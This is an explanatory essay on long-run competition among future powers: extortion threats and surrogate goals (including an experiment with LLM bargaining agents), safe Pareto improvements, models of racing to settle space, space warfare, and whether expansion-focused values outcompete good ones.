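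The table shows whether Forethought thinks trade would lead to a "mostly-great" future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could. Forethought assumes that threats that are carried out use a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Correct moral view | Bad things do not weigh heavily | Bad things weigh heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, good and bad offset first | Likely | Unlikely |
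| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No upper limit | Uncertain | Unlikely |

On views that count good and bad separately, the future would be worth at most zero if the lower limit on value is at least as far from zero as the upper limit. If the lower limit is much further from zero or does not exist, the future would probably be worth less than zero. The uncertain case depends on whether the correct view is resource-compatible with other common views.

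If powers could prevent such threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views. Forethought concludes that, because nobody knows which moral view is correct, people should try hard to prevent these threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. In a Forethought summary, MacAskill says that trade and partial moral agreement are enough to raise the future's expected value to well over 1 per cent of the best possible, but he warns that this estimate leaves out the risk of vast suffering.

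### Refusing to give in

If Bob never gives in, Alice has no reason to threaten him. In the earlier example, she gains 20 if he gives in and loses 5 if she has to carry out the threat, so threatening him is worthwhile only if he gives in more than 20 per cent of the time. If she lost only 0.2 by carrying out the threat, he would need to give in just 1 per cent of the time. If Bob then gives in 2 per cent of the time, Alice will threaten him and will carry out the threat in 98 cases out of 100. A policy of almost always refusing can therefore lead to more executed threats than a policy of giving in.

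The policy also works only if Alice learns of it before she commits to carrying out her threat. If she has already committed, she will carry it out when Bob refuses.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann adds that extortionists lose income when a target adopts such a policy. They might punish the target to discourage others from doing the same, and they would aim the punishment at what the target really cares about.

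### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposes redirecting threats towards something harmless. An agent that fears death threats could also come to care strongly about preventing something meaningless, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere, and if the agent refused, the worst result would be a useless sphere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

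People cannot easily change what they care about, but they could build an AI negotiator with a surrogate goal. Suppose Bob's negotiator is built to treat Alice burning 5 units of her own resources as exactly as bad as her spending 5 on cruelty. Bob can still lose resources, because Alice is as likely as before to get 20 units from him. But if the negotiator refuses, no animals suffer. In the formula, *k* falls to zero. If executed threats use 1 per cent of resources, they then reduce the future's value by 1 per cent, whereas with a *k* of 99 they would eliminate all of it.

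The surrogate goal works only if Alice believes the negotiator has it, because otherwise she will threaten animals. The goal should also rarely matter outside threats, so that the negotiator does not waste effort on it.

The surrogate should be about as attractive to threaten as the original. If it is more attractive, Bob will face more extortion, and if it is less attractive, Alice will go back to threatening animals. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, notes that this balance is hard to achieve when only the threatener knows how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation.

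A surrogate goal can also be unstable. Once an agent adopts one, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to abandon it. The agent must therefore commit to keeping the goal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business that an AI agent represents. In one, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. Each scenario also has a version in which the person making the threat says they will burn the money instead. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it normally gave in to the original one.

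Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. In the other, the model identifies a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a separate conversation. The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless.

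The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn without any threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and their only options were to give in or refuse. Because the scenarios were fixed, the experiments do not show whether a real extortionist would believe the surrogate goal was real and change its threats.

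### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. It is safe if this is true however the two sides would otherwise have bargained, so they can accept it without first agreeing on a fair division or on who would have backed down.

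DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who, instead of fighting over a territory, could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as a war would. Neither party loses bargaining power, and both avoid the destruction of war.

In the 2022 scheme, the two sides give their representatives new goals, so each must be able to verify what the other's representative wants. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that others can check afterwards and that courts or concern for reputation could enforce. The players first promise what they will do in reality after each possible result of a symbolic game. They then play that game by writing down their moves.

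Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply this to the version of Chicken described earlier, but let the second player concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this alone, but the total of 8 is more than the 6 they could otherwise share, and the first player can promise to give the second player part of the 8.

| Symbolic moves | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | New payoffs | What the players do in reality |
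|---|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with a chance of 5 in 12, otherwise both swerve |
| First drives on, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second drives on | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to drive on or swerve. If they act on those reasons in the same way as before, no result is worse for either player. The scheme depends on their doing so, and on both players keeping their promises after they see the result.

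Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games in each of seven sizes. Payments made improvements more common and more valuable. But they generally made it harder to agree on one, because players could also use payments to compete over the gains.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their model, a program can follow its usual strategy but propose something better if that strategy leads to a clash. In the meeting example, assistants that insist on different times could fall back on slot 3, giving each employer 1 instead of 0. They show that players do no worse by being willing to accept such a fallback. This result assumes that programs can read each other exactly and that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate.

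The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that powers may demand more if they expect clashes to be less damaging. Their rivals would then have a reason to reject measures that limit the damage. A power may therefore have to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Banning extortion

Powers could also agree to forbid extortion and punish anyone who attempts it. Forethought doubts that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

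Suppose a power expects to gain 20 from extortion and to lose only 2 to threats against it. It will accept a ban on extortion only if it gets something worth at least 18 in return, but giving it that much is close to giving in to the extortion. A ban therefore has the best chance if most powers expect to lose from extortion and are together strong enough to restrain the others.

A ban on threats would require judges to tell a threat from an offer to trade. The difference may depend on why a power took up a harmful activity, and inspecting its AI systems' instructions could provide evidence of its motive. But the ban would itself rely on threats of punishment, and its enforcers might have to carry some of them out.

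### Would capable agents carry out threats?

Carrying out a threat, like fighting a war, leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, so highly capable agents might almost never let it happen. Kokotajlo considers the objection that people today rarely make brutal threats or fight costly battles over them. He replies that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, that others would find such a commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against. He also points out that people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority can stop them. Still, he is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

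*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that the systems or their developers might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

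More capable powers could also carry out fewer threats but extort just as much. If Alice knew exactly how much Bob would give up, she would never demand more than that, so she would never have to carry out a threat, but she could still take resources from him every time.

Even rare executed threats could do serious damage. If *k* is 99, executed threats that use just 0.1 per cent of resources would remove a tenth of the future's value. Nobody has evidence precise enough to show whether agents far more capable than people would stay below that level. There is also little public research on threats. Forethought, which has not studied them in depth, says people are reluctant to publish because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely.

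## The race to settle space

Powers that never fight or threaten one another can still waste resources by racing for things nobody owns yet. The cosmic commons, the matter and energy beyond Earth, is by far the largest of these. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how settlers would behave if they spread from star to star with no authority over them. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but the model applies equally to humanity's descendants.

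### Hanson's wave of settlers

Hanson calls stars and other places with concentrated resources "oases". A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. After a time, the colony uses the resources it has built up to send new seeds to other oases. Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to the first seed that lands there. Hanson leaves out any differences in how much effort it takes to defend an oasis.

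Each colony chooses which oases to aim for, how long to grow before launching, and how many seeds to send. It also chooses how fast and how far they fly, and how much to spend on making them "hard", or resistant to damage. If a colony grows for a time *s* and its seeds then fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, its descendants advance at an average speed of

*x*/(*s* + *x*/*v*).

Suppose one group of settlers grows for 20 years at each star, then flies 10 light-years to the next at half the speed of light (0.5c). The flight takes another 20 years, so the group advances at an average of 0.25c. A rival group grows for 25 years at each star so that it can launch seeds at 0.8c. Its flights take 12.5 years, so it advances at about 0.267c. After a million years, it is nearly 17,000 light-years ahead and reaches every new star first. The frontier eventually holds only settlers whose strategy gives the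 highest average speed, even if few of the original settlers cared about speed.

A group dies out if fewer than one seed per colony survives on average. Hanson shows that at the frontier, the average is exactly one. If two of a colony's 1,000 seeds founded new colonies, its descendants would have pulled ahead had it launched a little earlier or aimed a little further. Losses in transit therefore cancel out all the growth at the colonies.

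Frontier settlers also devote a great deal of their resources to hardening their seeds against damage. Suppose the risk of damage is the same for every light-year and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the flight. Halving the risk per light-year raises the chance of survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises the chance to one in a thousand. A thousand of the hardest seeds would produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

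Bad luck makes some colonies fall behind. They find more oases already occupied, so they take poorer ones, and each generation stays longer before launching. If they have inherited the frontier's values, they still want to catch up and will not stay where growth is slow, so they never settle some oases. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

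The model thus predicts that settlers will burn the resources that support fast growth and ignore many of the rest. But Hanson never estimates what fraction of all resources is lost, so the paper demonstrates less waste than its title suggests. His equations are compatible with a wave that consumes most of a galaxy and with one that consumes less than a millionth of it.

The results also depend on strong assumptions. They assume that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone, that settlers differ in their values, that their colonies act independently, and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest to prevail. Hanson thinks his most serious omission may be slower waves of settlers with different values, who could use what the first wave left. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time, so much of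 what the first wave ignored might still be used.

Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors largely untouched. Hanson replied in an email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to work out a model to see.

### Coordinating before the settlers leave

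In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes how such settlers might live a million years from now. Frontier colonies spend little on luxuries and disregard what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave. He neither praises nor condemns this future, and he thinks the settlers could still find value and happiness in their hard lives.

According to the essay, the outcome depends on how far our descendants coordinate. A strong central government might ensure for a million years that all settlers had nearly the same personality. If that personality preferred slow settlement, settlement would be slow. Without such coordination, the fastest settlers would take over the frontier.

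The crucial period begins when competitive travel between stars first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Suppose rule-breakers leave at 0.9c and enforcers follow 100 years later at 0.95c. The enforcers catch up after the rule-breakers have travelled about 1,700 light-years in 1,900 years. If technology has stopped improving and both sides fly at 0.9c, the enforcers never catch up.

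A few powers could be enough to start the race. Hanson suggests that his model might describe the frontier well even if only one or two of the original settlers were willing to sacrifice everything else to win, as long as the competition lasted for enough generations. An agreement among most of the powers would then fail if one power stayed out and the others could not stop its launches.

The essay gives a more hopeful account than the 1998 paper of what happens behind the frontier. A frontier colony could leave a tiny fraction of its resources to people who wanted to stay, and this would hardly slow it down. Those people could develop their own oasis and then settle abandoned ones nearby, so the region would end up full of activity. In that case, settlers would eventually use most of what the wave had left behind, and only the resources burned by the frontier would be wasted.

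Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. One assumption is that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in a single voyage, so settlers must stop often along the way.

### What extra speed costs

The energy needed to bring a mass *m* to speed *v* is

(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

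Launching a probe at 0.99c takes about 6.1 *mc*², where *mc*² is the energy that would come from converting the probe's whole mass into energy. Launching it at 0.999c takes about 21.4 *mc*², or 3.5 times as much. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster probe arrives about 9 million years earlier.

A probe must also slow down when it arrives. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) gives a formula for the mass it needs if it brakes with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light. At 0.99c, the probe must start with 14 times the mass of its payload, and at 0.999c with 45 times. The table combines this formula with the launch energy.

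| Speed | Launch energy for each unit of mass, in *mc*² | Launch mass for each unit of payload | Launch energy for each unit of payload, in *mc*² | Arrival after light, over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 111 million years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 14 | 86 | 10 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 45 | 960 | 1 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 141 | 9,900 | 100,000 years |

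If a probe must carry fuel for braking, going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 11 times as much energy instead of 3.5 times. Going on to 0.9999c takes another ten times as much and saves only 900,000 years. Weaker rockets make high speeds almost impossible. By Sandberg's formula, a probe that brakes with a fusion rocket needs about 100 times its payload's mass at 0.5c and more than 4 billion times at 0.99c. A probe could avoid carrying this fuel by braking against thin gas with a magnetic sail, or by travelling so far that the expansion of the universe slowed it down.

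Speed also makes the journey more dangerous. A grain of dust hits a fast probe like a bomb, and the gas between the stars irradiates it. Sandberg calculates that in this gas, a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a thin rod of the same length could reach about 0.99995c before getting that hot. Heavier shielding helps, but it adds mass that the launch must accelerate and the rocket must stop.

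Without rivals, a power would have little reason to hurry. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but slowly. If the greatest reachable distance is about 15 billion light-years, as Sandberg estimates, each year of delay loses roughly one five-billionth of the reachable volume. A thousand-year pause to agree on rules would lose about one part in five million. With rivals, however, arriving slightly earlier could decide who owns a galaxy for ever.

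### Sandberg's race with few generations

Sandberg considers a civilisation with mature technology that can turn matter completely into energy and launch probes directly at distant galaxies. Its probes make a few very long journeys, so selection has few generations to act on. Suppose fast settlers leave 1 per cent more descendants per generation than slow ones. After two generations, their numbers have grown by about 2 per cent relative to the slow settlers. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would take 10,000 generations, and by then almost everyone at the frontier would descend from fast settlers.

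The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, which gives long-distance travellers some reason to stop. A probe launched once at 0.5c can reach about 4 billion light-years. If it stops every billion years to accelerate again, it can reach about 7.5 billion. But stops that far apart still leave very little time for selection.

When two groups race from the same starting point, the richer one wins because it can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but a rival that knew this could do the same. Sandberg therefore expects the poorer group to benefit from secrecy, surprise and an early launch. But launching early can also be a mistake, because over a billion light-years, a speed gain of only one billionth of the speed of light justifies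 waiting a year.

The poorer group can also win by first gathering resources from nearby stars. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies to a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. If its rival launched immediately, it could reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If the rival first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster, it can arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than 7 years is not enough to win, and gathering for more than 40 gives the richer group too large a head start. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

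Sandberg finds that a race for speed would consume only a very small share of the resources within reach. A single solar system, converted entirely into energy and probes, could send at least five million kilograms of probes at 0.96c to each of about 10²² stars. One solar system can supply the energy for a launch at γ = 2, and a launch at γ = 100 million would take about 100 million times as much. The faster launch would therefore use at most about 100 million of the 10²² solar systems, or one part in 100 trillion. If the probes also carried ideal braking fuel, the share would still be below one millionth.

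He makes an exception for powers that have reached the highest possible speed and keep competing. They might send huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one arrives first by chance, and this could use up any amount of matter. He also warns that settlers who lose contact with one another can no longer agree on rules, and that early conflict could destroy far more value than the launches themselves. He thinks most of the value of resources lies in saving them for the far future, partly because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. He cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰.

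### More ships instead of faster ships

In a 2026 online discussion, Wei Dai argued that settlers could waste resources by sending more ships, including warships and escorts, even if extra speed no longer helped. In his simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of their total spending, as in Tullock's contest. Each spends a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns, and ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had spent nothing and split the second galaxy equally, each would have a whole galaxy.

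The loss depends on the size of the prize compared with what the players own at the start. If they competed for 100 galaxies instead of one, each would use up everything it had, but together they would lose only one galaxy out of 101. The waste becomes large if the resources of every newly settled galaxy go into another contest of the same kind. Settlers might then use up about half of each galaxy to compete for the next.

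Other participants doubted this, because if a power can send probes across the reachable universe at the start, most of the race is over before settlers can use the resources along the way. Dai replied that settlers might be unable to compete over such distances, perhaps because direct voyages are practical only up to about ten times the usual gap between galaxies. Colonies in the middle would then always have new targets. He added that they might use small black holes to turn a star's matter into energy quickly.

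If settlers have to rely on starlight, they can use little of a star's energy during the race. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a 10-million-year race that used all its light would consume a thousandth of its lifetime output. One participant who had studied the question once thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources. He later lowered his estimate to about a 30 per cent chance, partly because probes could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. He also thought that nobody yet had strong arguments either way.

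If fast probes could collect fuel without stopping, they might scatter or consume resources along their whole route instead of only where they launch. To use matter along its path, a probe moving at nearly the speed of light must bring that matter up to its own speed, which means throwing other matter backwards. Nobody has shown that such a probe could outrun one that coasts, and the energy needed to collect the matter might slow it down.

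### Holding what one has settled

A race makes sense only if those who arrive first can keep what they find. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, examines whether they could by imagining a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. He notes that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details.

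A laser beam gives no warning, but the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but would struggle to hit small habitats that changed course at random. Fast projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. But a defender that saw one launched at 0.9c would have more than 250,000 years to prepare, and would only need to push the projectile slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years in full view, then fight an enemy with all its industry close by.

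*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, argues that laser beams would spread much more than Millidge allows. By the standard formula, near-infrared light from a laser 5,000 kilometres wide would cover a spot about 12 million kilometres across at Andromeda. To focus the beam on a target a few hundred kilometres wide, the laser would have to be roughly as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique also estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile an hour before impact would take 10²⁰ joules, about a millionth of the energy the attacker would need to launch it at 0.9c. It therefore accepts that defence probably has the advantage.

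This advantage is weaker between neighbouring stars. Over four light-years, an attacker's information is eight years out of date instead of 5 million, and a projectile at 0.9c gives the defender about five months' warning. A new colony also has few defences, and Millidge expects young civilisations clustered around their stars to be vulnerable to a surprise attack. If two rival probes reach a star within a few years of each other, the later one might still win, so each power would have a reason to send weapons with its settlers.

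Destroying a settled system may also be easier than conquering it. Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that a moderately developed colony can repel invaders with few resources but might not survive long-distance weapons. A power that only wants resources gains nothing by destroying them. Sandberg adds that defenders can deter conquest by threatening to destroy their own resources before an invader can take them. Neither argument applies to an attacker who hates the defender or wants to make an example of it. Millidge also treats ideological hatred as an exception.

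If defence is strong, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin concludes from Millidge's essay that a settlement period of a few million years will largely decide who owns the universe, and that later wars will waste few resources. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that owners might later trade or give away star systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the original one.

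Strong defence reduces waste from fighting after settlement but can increase waste from racing beforehand. Suppose a star system is worth 100 to each of two equal powers. If the first to arrive will keep it forever, then in Tullock's model they spend a total of 50 on getting there. If the winner has an even chance of losing the system later, the prize is worth 50 and they spend a total of 25, but they may then fight over it. If both powers respected claims made before anyone arrived, they would avoid both kinds of waste, because the owner could travel slowly without losing the system.

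The number of contenders matters too, and it can grow during the race. Three powers might begin it, but there could soon be billions of competitors if each colony makes its own decisions. The powers could prevent this if their colonies kept to their original instructions, which digital settlers could check against stored copies, as MacAskill imagines for a constitution. Any race would then be among the original three powers.

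### Orbits and the solar system

A race within the solar system could begin much sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought the first power to start a Dyson swarm, a huge array of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage if no one had already gained one through AI. The reader guessed that this was 10 to 35 years away.

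Suppose a power starts with solar collectors that produce one gigawatt, as much as a large power station, and the collectors can copy themselves fast enough to double their total output every year. After about 14 years they produce more energy than the world uses today. After about 27 years they collect as much sunlight as falls on Earth, and after about 58 years they use the Sun's entire output. If a rival starts a year later and neither side interferes with the other, the leader holds two thirds of the Sun's output once all of it is being collected. With a five-year lead, it holds 97 per cent.

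Rivals would therefore have some years to respond before the leader's industry in space exceeded all industry on Earth. Another reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* replied that the contest might be over before then. A power that can build self-replicating factories in space can presumably build them on Earth too, and everyone with that technology will rush to expand their economy. A lead in industry on Earth could then decide who wins in space. But heat and limited land would eventually slow growth on Earth, so a power that was behind there might still gain by moving into space early.

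Much of the spending in this race would produce something useful, as with AI chips, but the energy used to launch a probe can't be recovered. The waste would come from equipment that competing powers built too early, duplicated or destroyed in fighting. The larger danger is that space is divided extremely unequally, or that powers go to war to prevent this.

War is also easier within the solar system. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth, so an attacker's information is almost current. A half-built swarm on predictable orbits would be an easy target, and rivals on Earth could damage it for much less than it cost to build. But the short distances help powers reach agreements, because they can inspect one another's equipment and respond to a violation within days or months.

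States already compete for position in orbit. *Embracing orbital warfare*, from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, describes them manoeuvring satellites to spy on, threaten or gain an advantage over rivals without starting an open conflict. At *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, an event held by the American think tank CSIS, one speaker said that nearly every country in a survey of space weapons had some means of electronic warfare, but that far fewer had weapons more likely to escalate a conflict.

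Experts disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage in orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites favour the defender, because an attacker has to destroy so many of them. But satellites cannot hide or retreat to fortified positions, which favours whoever strikes first. Large networks may protect communications but not a few big factories or power stations, which would be much harder to replace.

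The outcome of this early race would strongly affect any later race between the stars. If one power controlled most of the solar system's industry, Sandberg's model implies that it could beat its rivals to every destination they openly aimed for. It would have little need to use extra resources, since its rivals could not keep up. If several powers had equal shares, they would preserve the balance between them but would also have the strongest reasons to race.

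## Whether competition favours those who care least what resources are for

Powers racing to claim stars can agree to slow down if they trust one another and would all rather save their resources. A power that wants a galaxy only as fuel for reaching the next loses nothing by racing, so it has no reason to agree.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stressed this difference in a 2025 talk about whether good values can survive competition. His main example was agents he called "locusts", which value expansion for its own sake. He later suggested "power maximiser" instead, because "locusts" makes them sound like pests. Locusts that only wanted to consume as much as possible might accept a slower race in return for more galaxies, but their rival would then be giving up resources it wanted to protect.

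The problem would remain even if people solved two more familiar ones. First, Carlsmith expects advanced AI to outcompete human workers at almost everything, though people could still own AI systems that earn money and fight for them. Second, it may be hard to make AI systems pursue their owners' aims. Carlsmith asks what happens if owners succeed at this but the aims themselves put them at a disadvantage.

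### The strategy-stealing assumption

One hopeful answer is that a power with good values can gather resources the same way its rivals do and differ only in what it then does with them. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants as many paper clips as possible. They can fight, trade and settle space by the same methods until the end, when the utilitarian creates happy minds and the machine makes paper clips.

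*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to people competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

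Christiano begins with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the other 99. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that people can expect to keep their 99 per cent. The people can be divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, none of the 100 contestants has an advantage, and each can expect a hundredth of the total. By the same reasoning, locusts that start with 1 per cent of resources should end up with about 1 per cent of the cosmos.

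This argument is about shares and leaves out how much the contestants destroy. People could keep 99 per cent of a total that war had reduced by half. They could also hold nearly all the influence and still suffer when threats are carried out.

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have shown it was true. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai suggested treating it as a goal instead, so that researchers would look for ways to make it true. He added that this makes sense only if the goal is achievable and flexible influence would get people most of what they really want. Otherwise, he said, it might be better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI, or to coordinate governments against it.

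Dai and Christiano also disagreed about patience. Suppose people and an unaligned AI each have 50 units. People spend half of theirs on present wants and invest the rest, while the AI invests everything. People then have 25 of the 75 units invested, so their long-run share falls from a half to a third. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage but would not change the basic dynamics. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, if people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term.

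Dai worried more broadly that people cannot copy a strategy they do not understand. An AI that deferred to its owner's wishes would also carry out its owner's mistakes, which rivals could exploit. Christiano answered that owners could leave the choice of strategy to the AI and ask it to acquire flexible influence while keeping them in control of that influence. This works only if their AI is trustworthy and about as capable as their rivals'. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

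### How good values could be a disadvantage

Locust values are the clearest case in which copying a rival might not work. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let settlers reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A power that wants to live in galaxies, or even to turn them into paper clips, would sacrifice a great deal of what it values for that speed, while locusts would lose nothing they care about.

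Carlsmith lists several other possible disadvantages. Moral constraints are the most familiar. A power that refuses to lie, steal or break treaties has fewer strategies to choose from than one that will do anything to win.

A winning strategy might also cause harm that only one side cares about. Suppose a power could raise its output from 100 to 120 by using digital workers who suffer, but it counts their suffering as a loss of 30. If it copies a rival that does this, it ends up with 90 by its own standards, down from 100. If it refuses, the rival has a fifth more resources to use in the next stage of the competition.

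Some values make the powers that hold them more vulnerable. A power that cares about biological humans must protect bodies that need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while a rival made entirely of machines can scatter copies of itself. A power may also need to check that its distant colonies and AI systems still share its values. Rivals that do not care what their descendants want can skip these checks.

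Some values may also spread more easily through persuasion than others, whatever their merits. Finally, incautious powers may move faster even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. If one power spends a century deciding what to do with space while its rival leaves at once, and both travel at the same speed from the same place, the rival will reach every destination first. It would then own the galaxies, even though it might have regretted its plans had it thought about them.

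These disadvantages do not all favour bad values. A cruel power may have rigid taboos or a vulnerable population, and a good one may gain allies because others trust it. Carlsmith admits that he can make the assumption fail by picking the most awkward rival from all possible value systems, and that such a rival may never exist. Competitiveness also depends on the kind of contest. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and values that win a war might similarly do badly in trade or settlement.

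However, Carlsmith expects some pressure towards locust values even where nobody holds them fully. A power that begins to enjoy growth for its own sake may grow slightly faster than one that treats growth only as a means. That power's most expansionist colonies may then grow faster than its others.

### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman examined how large the locusts' advantage would be. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into many people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even misery. Shulman reasoned that if the two divided the accessible universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

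Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could compete almost equally by postponing what they want. They would travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn resources into good lives. Their probes would have to carry instructions to do this, but any probe able to cross space and build industry would already carry a huge amount of data. He supposed that the instructions might increase that data by one part in a billion and, because the data is only a small part of a probe, might slow the probe by one part in a trillion.

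By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. At nearly the speed of light, they would arrive about four days after the Locusts. Random differences in the distance between stars, or a collision with dust, would matter far more than this delay.

This result depends on a limit to how far settlers can travel. Because the universe is expanding, they can reach only the nearest several billion light-years, which is too short a distance for a very small difference in speed to decide the race. If they could travel a trillion trillion light-years, the same tiny handicap would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them.

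The figure of one part in a trillion measures only the burden of carrying instructions, not how much the Locusts gain by burning the resources they pass. Shulman discussed that gain separately and gave examples of how poor the returns might become. Locusts might dismantle whole solar systems for a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up with the frontier, or use clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that helped the frontier travel one part in a trillion faster. The Eudaimonians would copy such measures early on if doing so won enough new territory. They would stop as the unclaimed territory ran out, and would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

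How much the two civilisations would have left depends on how often settlers have to stop. In a worst case, settlers spread outwards in equal hops and must burn everything they pass to keep up. Only the outermost layer then survives, and the civilisations divide it evenly.

| Hops to the edge | Share of all resources that survives | Share the Eudaimonians get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 44% |
| 5 | 49% | 24% |
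| 10 | 27% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.5% |

Even in this worst case, patience preserves much of the value if hops are very long, as in Sandberg's account, but it could preserve almost nothing if they are short, as in Hanson's frontier model. The actual loss would be smaller than in the worst case if burning an entire region gave settlers little extra speed.

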